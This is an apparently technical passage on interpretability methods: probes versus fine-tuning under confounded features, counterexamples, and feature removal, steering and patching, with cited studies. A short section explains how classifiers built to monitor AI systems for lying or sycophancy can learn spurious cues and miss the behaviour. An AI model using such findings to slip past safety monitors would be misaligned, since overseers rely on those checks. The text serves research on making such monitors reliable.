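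Comparing each movement with a decisive margin is fairer, because the probe's regularisation shrinks its log-odds. The probe's 0.22 nats is between 1 and 4 per cent of such a margin, and fine-tuning's 2.2 nats is between 7 and 22 per cent. By this measure fine-tuning still responds more, by a factor of about six, compared with seventeen in the raw averages.

The squared-length rule helps explain why the probe responds so little when a feature that barely affects the average becomes much more pronounced. Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger feature shifts the average by 3 units and the weaker one by 0.5. Their strengths are proportional to the squares of these shifts, 9 and 0.25. Doubling the weaker shift raises 0.25 to only 1, so the difference falls only from 8.75 to 8.

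The 58 per cent figure for near-ties is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected if chance alone decided each run. The average movement of 6.7 nats is better evidence of a real effect. However, the researchers always strengthened the feature that had lost, and a feature that loses one noisy run tends to do better in the next. Retraining on the unaltered passages would show how much of the movement comes from this tendency.

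### Safety-related features in a larger model

With Qwen3-1.7B, lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and AI self-reference are among the weakest features, while language and leetspeak are among the strongest. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor an AI system with a classifier. If every example of sycophancy a developer collects has a user seeking validation, the classifier may learn to recognise users who seek validation and then miss sycophancy towards anyone else.

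The researchers repeated the contests between safety-related and other features on Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many weights. Under fine-tuning, all of the safety-related features became stronger. Harmfulness gained a lot, while the others gained less and mostly remained weak. Naming also worked well for all of them in the larger model, even for lying. The mean-pooled probe generally responded less to both changes.

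A larger model has probably learned more facts and follows instructions better, so it may more easily detect that a claim is false and answer on that basis. But Qwen3.6-27B also belongs to a later generation of models, so its size may not be the only cause. The study's comparison with Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation as the original model, provides some support for an effect of size, because the fine-tuning ranking changed much more than the probe ranking.

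Larger models can be easier to probe even when probe rankings stay stable. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam-detection probes on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models often needed fewer examples of spam to reach the same accuracy, though the trend was not perfectly regular. If every feature becomes easier to extract as models grow, a probe can learn each one from fewer examples and still rely on the same feature in each pair.

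### Adding counterexamples

*Counterexamples* are training passages from the conflict cells whose labels follow the weaker feature, such as English code with the label for code. Unlike the changes described so far, they give the classifier labels that contradict the stronger feature. For both fine-tuning and probing, the researchers found that the number of counterexamples mattered, rather than their share of the training data. Earlier experiments by Lovering and colleagues could not separate the two because the number and share rose together.

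For the simplest linear probe, the algebra predicts the opposite. Let *a* be half the shift from the stronger feature and *b* half the shift from the weaker one. If a share ε of each training class consists of counterexamples, the difference between the class means becomes 2[(1 − 2ε)*a* + *b*], and the margin of the stronger feature is

2[(1 − 2ε)|*a*|² − |*b*|² + 2ε *a·b*]

In the earlier example, |*a*|² = 9, |*b*|² = 5 and *a·b* = 3, so the expression in brackets is 4 − 12ε. The classifier shifts from one feature to the other when a third of the training passages are counterexamples, whether there are 30 passages or 30,000.

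With weaker regularisation, adding more ordinary passages makes little difference to the probe, but each new counterexample has a large effect. This is because a passage's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. If the probe classifies an ordinary passage correctly at 6 nats, 1 − *p* is about 0.0025. For a counterexample that it gets wrong at 6 nats, 1 − *p* is about 0.9975, or 400 times as much.

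The argument also applies to fine-tuning because it uses the same loss. For the probes, the finding suggests that the penalty was strong, but not strong enough for the simplest algebra to hold once the data included counterexamples. A direct test would keep the number of counterexamples fixed and make the rest of the training set ten times larger.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments indirectly support the idea that the number of rare examples matters more than their share of the training data. With only 1 to 10 spam messages for training, their best probes scored 0.045 AUC higher on average with 1,750 ordinary emails than with an equally small number, even though spam made up a much smaller share of the data. However, their linear probes gave extra weight to the rarer class, which largely cancels the effect of its share, and the experiment did not involve two confounded features.

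### Training on a third cell

The researchers also added a whole conflict cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth cell. In the running example, a developer who wants a code detector would add Spanish prose with the label Y and test on English code.

Across the 663 pairs, the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. In 69 per cent of cases, the classifier labelled the fourth cell correctly. The classifier failed systematically when the stronger feature's advantage exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third cell had almost no effect when the competing feature transformed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

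A classifier can fail on the fourth cell without following language alone. Spanish passages now appear with both labels, so language can't explain the training data. The rule "X only if the text is both Spanish and code" fits all three training cells but mislabels English code.

A classifier can behave this way even if it only adds up the effects of the two features. In that case, its log-odds of X over Y in the four cells satisfy

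English code = Spanish code + English prose − Spanish prose

Suppose the classifier gives Spanish code 8 nats, English prose −14 and Spanish prose −4. It labels all three training cells correctly. But changing Spanish to English lowers the score by 10 nats (from −4 to −14 for prose), so English code gets 8 − 10 = −2 and the classifier mislabels it.

A strong competing feature makes this error more likely, because training can fit all three cells without reducing that feature's effect much. This would explain why the method fails at large differences in strength. Collecting only one kind of counterexample is therefore riskiest when the intended feature is weak. A developer who can find even a few examples of English code should include them in training, or at least keep them for testing.

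### Is fine-tuning easier to steer?

The grid study concludes that when a developer can't fully remove a spurious correlation, fine-tuning may be easier to steer towards the intended feature than a probe. The results for naming, intensity and model size support this for mean-pooled probes, but not for probes in general. If naming shifted a decision-token probe as much as a fine-tuned classifier, the advantage would come from where the classifier reads the model, and a developer could get it without changing the weights. Counterexamples also affected both methods, so a developer can steer even a mean-pooled probe through its training data.

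Being able to steer a classifier from one feature to the other helps the person building it, provided they check the result on passages where the two features conflict. This check is needed because an instruction that worked for one pair of features may not work for another.

The same steerability makes it harder to measure the original model. Suppose a fine-tuned classifier classifies by language after training with a neutral prompt, but by code after training with a prompt that names code. Neither result alone shows the model's preference, because each depends on the prompt as well as the pretrained weights. The mean-pooled probe gives steadier results, but it mainly measures something narrower, which feature shifts the averaged activations more. A researcher who uses fine-tuning as a measurement could train with several prompts and report how the margin varies. A preference for language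 that persists when the prompt names code is stronger evidence about the pretrained model than one that appears only with unexplained labels.

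## Testing use by changing the model's activations

Fine-tuning measures the preferences of the fine-tuned model, even when those preferences persist under every prompt, and probing measures the decisions of an added classifier. Neither method alone can therefore show which features the original model uses. To find out, a researcher has to change how the original model represents a feature and see whether the model's own decision changes.

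There are three common ways to do this. For an activation *h* and a direction *u* of length 1 that represents the feature, they are:

- **Removal** replaces *h* with *h* − (*u·h*)*u*, which has no component along *u*.
- **Steering** replaces *h* with *h* + α*u*, which pushes it towards one value of the feature.
- **Patching** replaces *h* with the activation that the model computed for a different input.

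The rest of the model then runs as usual. Researchers can apply the same changes to a probe or a fine-tuned classifier to find out what that classifier uses.

### Removing a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed six linguistic features from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier to detect it, deleted the directions that the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier beat always guessing the most common value by more than one percentage point. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly.

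| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
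| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would score about 59 per cent, but removing the boundary information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing information about the broad part of speech reduced it by 32 points. Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced the model's accuracy, although six features are too few to measure a correlation well.

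The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it needed little information from the context. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase ends slightly when it has to predict a hidden word.

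The figures for grammatical relations are much harder to interpret. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions removes almost all the information in them, whether or not it relates to grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests and compares the original procedure with *mean projection*, which deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of the other classes. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. Each random control removes the same number of directions as the method it is compared with.

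| Feature removed | Original procedure | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In two of the three cases, the original procedure did less damage than random deletion, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the feature. Mean projection passed this control in all three. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 15 points with mean projection, compared with 85 with the original procedure, which suggests that most of the original drop came from the loss of other information. LEACE, a more elaborate method that provably removes all linearly decodable information about a feature, gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first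 because it is simpler, but warn that a few extreme activations can distort the means.

For a feature with two values, mean projection deletes a single direction, the difference of means. The simplest linear probe uses the same direction.

### Damage to correlated features

Deleting random directions doesn't control for damage to a correlated feature. Suppose a researcher estimates the language direction from Spanish code and English prose. The difference of means combines the language shift and the code shift. In the earlier example, where half the language shift was *a* = (3, 0) and half the code shift was *b* = (1, 2), deleting the combined direction reduces *a* to (0.6, −1.2) and *b* to (−0.6, 1.2). Their squared lengths fall from 9 and 5 to 1.8 each. A classifier that relied only on code would lose much of its signal, and the researcher might conclude that it had relied on language.

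Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe for one feature can also give weight to an imperfectly correlated one, even when the intended feature alone would classify every example correctly. Using the correlated feature widens the gap between the classes without improving accuracy.

The researchers then applied the original removal procedure to classifiers they had trained on texts with only one value of the unwanted feature. These classifiers could not have learned to rely on the feature, so removing it should have made no difference. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the researchers removed information about negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. In a synthetic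 task, when the researchers stopped the removal early, the classifier relied more on the unwanted feature than it had before.

Balancing the passages over all four cells, as the grid study did when it measured activation shifts, offers some protection. But if the two shifts point partly in the same direction, deleting the direction of one still removes part of the other. In the example, deleting the direction of *a* reduces *b* from (1, 2) to (0, 2).

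### Later layers can restore what a researcher removes

Removal can also fail to change a decision that depends on the feature. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. With the words visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the new probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Removal from the upper layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

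The later layers had apparently rebuilt much of the information, probably from traces that linear removal had missed. But with the words hidden, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy after removal from the second layer.

A model may still use a feature even if removing it from one layer makes no difference. A stricter test is to remove the feature again after every later layer and train new probes to check that it has not returned.

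### Steering and probing favour different directions

Researchers often steer a model, or change what it does, by adding a probe's direction to its activations. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best direction for probing is also the best for steering, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared directions ranging from the covariance-adjusted probe to the plain difference of means. They compared them at the same level of side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no direction could do well merely by disrupting the model more.

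The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering for both concepts in all three models. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers, the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer. Probing worked best with a covariance adjustment, which gave AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference between true and false answers 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

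A simple example shows why the directions can differ. Suppose an activation is (*z + n*, *n*), where *z* is the feature and *n* is unrelated variation. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels *n* and leaves *z*. But changing the feature moves the activation along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's weights also changes the second number, which the feature doesn't affect.

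Steering experiments need to be compared with random pushes, because a push in any direction can change a decision that was nearly even. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that varied when the model was sampled repeatedly, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of this effect depended on the direction. Steering also corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of wrong answers where the model had produced the right answer at least once when sampled, but random pushes corrected 6, 6 and 9 per cent. Without the random control, a researcher might have concluded that steering helped the models recall facts.

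A strong steering effect shows only that a model *can* respond to a direction; the model may not depend on that direction in normal operation. In an unreviewed 2026 experiment, an independent researcher found directions for refusal and sycophancy that changed a model's behavior when added but sometimes not when removed. In Gemma-2, removing the difference of means for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 points. After the researcher corrected the direction for the main source of variation within each class, removing it lowered the rate by 17 points. The first removal failed because it used the wrong direction, so its failure didn't show that the model relied on no internal representation of refusal.

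### Copying activations between inputs

Patching doesn't require a direction. To test how a model chooses between "is" and "are", a researcher can run it on "The teacher" and on "The teachers", copy one activation from the second run into the first, and measure the change in the log-odds of "are" over "is". If *m* stands for those log-odds, the effect of the copied activation is

*m*(first input, with the activation from the second) − *m*(first input)

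Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used estimates of this effect to study verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. They split the activations into components with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then looked for the components with the largest effects, instead of patching whole activations.

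Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. This comparison slightly favours the components, since some of them were large remainders that the dictionary did not capture. In phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", some components detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, and others carried this information past the intervening clause to where the verb comes. A probe could not provide this evidence of use, but the part of the mechanism that the researchers traced in detail accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

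Patching every component separately would be slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient:

effect ≈ ∇*m*·(activation from second input − activation from first input)

Like the linear approximation in the kernel account of fine-tuning, this one can fail when the change is large. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They switched to averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations, which was more accurate. A researcher who relied on the quick estimate could dismiss early components that the model uses.

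Patching also copies everything that differs between the two inputs. "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ only in number and line up word for word, but a Spanish passage and its English translation differ in length and word order, so it is unclear which token's activation should replace which. Patching only at the decision token avoids this alignment problem, but the two passages must still match in every feature except language.

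### Editing a classifier of professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues also used their components to change whether a probe relies on gender or profession when the two are confounded in its training data. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies from the Bias in Bios data set. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, which included male nurses and female professors, for whom gender and profession predict different labels.

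The researchers found 67 components with a large effect on the classifier's decisions. They inspected the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to gendered language. They set the 55 components to zero, then retrained the classifier on the same confounded data. They needed no examples of male nurses or female professors.

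The last column of the table is calculated from the two accuracies, whose difference depends only on the conflict cells.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Follows gender in conflict cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 76% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 48% |
| 55 components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 16% |
| 55 components removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 9% |
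| Trained on all four cells | 93.0% | 49.4% | 6% |

Removing the components made the classifier mostly follow profession, where before it had mostly followed gender. This shows that the original classifier used those components and that the activations already contained information about profession. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers chose the neurons using labelled examples of all four combinations of gender and profession.

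The method's success depends on people being able to recognise which components are irrelevant. This is fairly easy for gender in a biography, which shows up in words such as "she" and "her". Sycophancy would be harder to separate from a user's wish for validation, since the two involve similar language. The experiment also explains only the decisions of a classifier added to Pythia-70M, so it doesn't show whether the model itself relies on gender when it predicts the next word of a biography.

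### Information that the output layer cannot yet read

A model can have information in its last activation that its own output layer ignores. In the agreement example, the model's preference for "are" over "is" depends on

*h*·(*u*_are − *u*_is)

where *u*_are and *u*_is are the output weights for the two words. If the activations of singular and plural subjects differ only at right angles to *u*_are − *u*_is, a probe can tell them apart perfectly while the model's choice between the words is no better than chance.

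He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested Pythia-6.9B after 512 training steps, less than half a per cent of the total. A linear probe on the last activation could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The researchers also read the same activations with output layers from other stages of training, excluding the finished model's, and even the best of these did no better than chance.

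They then looked for the part of the output layer responsible for the choice. They took activations from step 1,000 of the smaller Pythia-1B, read them with a reconstruction of the finished model's output layer, and deleted eight learned directions from that reconstruction. Accuracy on verb agreement fell from 90 per cent to 49 per cent, roughly chance. When they deleted eight comparable random directions instead, accuracy was 93 per cent.

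The gap between what the activations contain and what the model outputs was largest early in training and later closed on several tasks, so a finished model is unlikely to have such a large gap for something as useful as subject number. How long the gap lasted depended partly on how fast the output layer learned. Among the very small models that He and colleagues trained, it lasted longest in the one whose output layer learned most slowly.

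Even a finished model has a similar problem when the labels are the arbitrary letters X and Y, because the output weights for those letters have no obvious connection to Spanish or English. Removing the language direction from the untouched model would hardly change its choice between the letters, even if it relies on language in everything else it does. Fine-tuning could make language decide the answer by adjusting the output weights alone. The untouched model has to learn what the letters stand for in some other way before a test of its preference can be very informative.

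### Letting the untouched model choose from examples

Labelled examples in the prompt can supply that meaning without changing any weights, as in the grid study's in-context test. The prompt might label Spanish code as "X" and English prose as "Y", then present Spanish prose.

This test comes closest of any in the study to measuring what the unmodified model uses. It adds no classifier and takes the answer from the original weights and output layer, so any preference for language over code must come from pretraining and the prompt. But the examples in the prompt change the activations, so the test doesn't show what the model uses when it answers without them.

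On the earlier set of 21 features, the in-context ranking agreed with fine-tuning less well than the probe did, with a correlation of about 0.63 compared with the probe's 0.87. The probe's correlation was also about 0.63 on all 37 features, but the in-context test did not use that larger set.

That difference may be due to noise. Qwen3-1.7B hardly learned the task from examples, so its choices provide little information about which feature it would prefer. Its margins are also only about a sixth of the usual size, so the order of the examples, or a slight bias towards one letter in one of the two conflict cells, can easily outweigh them. With 32 pairs, each of the 21 features took part in only about three contests. If the correlation was calculated over the 32 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.36 to 0.80.

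A larger model would make this a much better test. Researchers could also swap the letters, shuffle the examples and keep only the pairs for which the model correctly labels new passages from the training cells. If the margins then became large and still agreed with the fine-tuning results, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning brings out preferences the original model already has.

### An experiment to connect the methods

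None of these studies shows how a fine-tuned classifier in the grid experiment reaches its decision. One way to find out would be to remove each confounded feature from the classifier's activations, separately at the passage tokens and at the decision token, and measure the margin again.

Take a classifier fine-tuned on Spanish code and English prose that follows language. Using passages from all four cells, a researcher would measure the average language shift at each layer, once for the passage tokens and once for the decision token. Because the language of every test passage is known, the researcher can then subtract half the shift from the activations of Spanish passages and add it to those of English ones:

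*h* − *a* for Spanish, *h* + *a* for English

Unlike deleting a whole direction, this correction leaves the average code shift intact even if the two shifts overlap. The researcher would repeat it after every layer, in case later layers restore the difference, and then do the same for code.

The test has to include the conflict cells. In the earlier numerical example, the mean-pooled probe favoured language by 8. Subtracting the language shift leaves only the code shift and changes the score to −2(|*b*|² + *a·b*) = −16, so the probe now follows code. It still labels every typical training passage correctly, because code alone is enough. Someone who measured only accuracy on the training cells would wrongly conclude that language had played no part.

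For the fine-tuned classifier, the results at the two positions would have different meanings:

| Removing language from the passage tokens | Removing language at the decision token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Margin falls | Margin falls | The classifier carries language information from the passage to the decision token and uses it there |
| Margin falls | No change | Language information reaches the decision token in a form that the average shift does not capture |
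| No change | Margin falls | The classifier uses language, but collects it from traces in the passage that the average shift does not capture |
| No change | No change | The classifier does not use language, or both removals were incomplete |

The last two rows are both possible, because the activations for Spanish and English text differ in far more than their averages. Training a non-linear probe to identify the language from the altered activations would show how much information about language remained.

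The size of the change also helps identify which features the classifier learned. Suppose it originally favors language over code by a margin of 5 nats. If removing language makes it favor code by 3 nats, it had learned both features, and language outweighed code. If the margin falls to zero and accuracy on the training cells drops to chance, it had learned only language. If removing *code* also lowers the classifier's preference for language, the two representations are probably entangled, or the intervention is doing general damage.

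Two controls would help detect such damage. One is to shift the activations by the same amount in random directions. The other, which follows from Kumar and colleagues' work on removal, uses a classifier fine-tuned to separate code from prose in English text only. Removing information about language from its activations should make little difference to its decisions on English passages. If it makes a large difference, the method is too unreliable for interpreting the other results.

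This test would be most informative on pairs where probing and fine-tuning disagree, such as a planted closing sentence and a style that runs through the whole passage. If the fine-tuned classifier follows the style once the sentence's shift is removed at only its own few tokens, this would support the idea that attention picks out the trigger.

The researcher could also measure the shifts in the original model and subtract those from the fine-tuned classifier's activations. If this works as well as subtracting the classifier's own shifts, fine-tuning probably taught the classifier to use a representation the original model already had. If only the classifier's own shifts work, fine-tuning has changed how the model represents the feature. Repeating the subtraction in the in-context test, on a model large enough to do the task, would show whether the original model depends on the same representation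 when classifying text.
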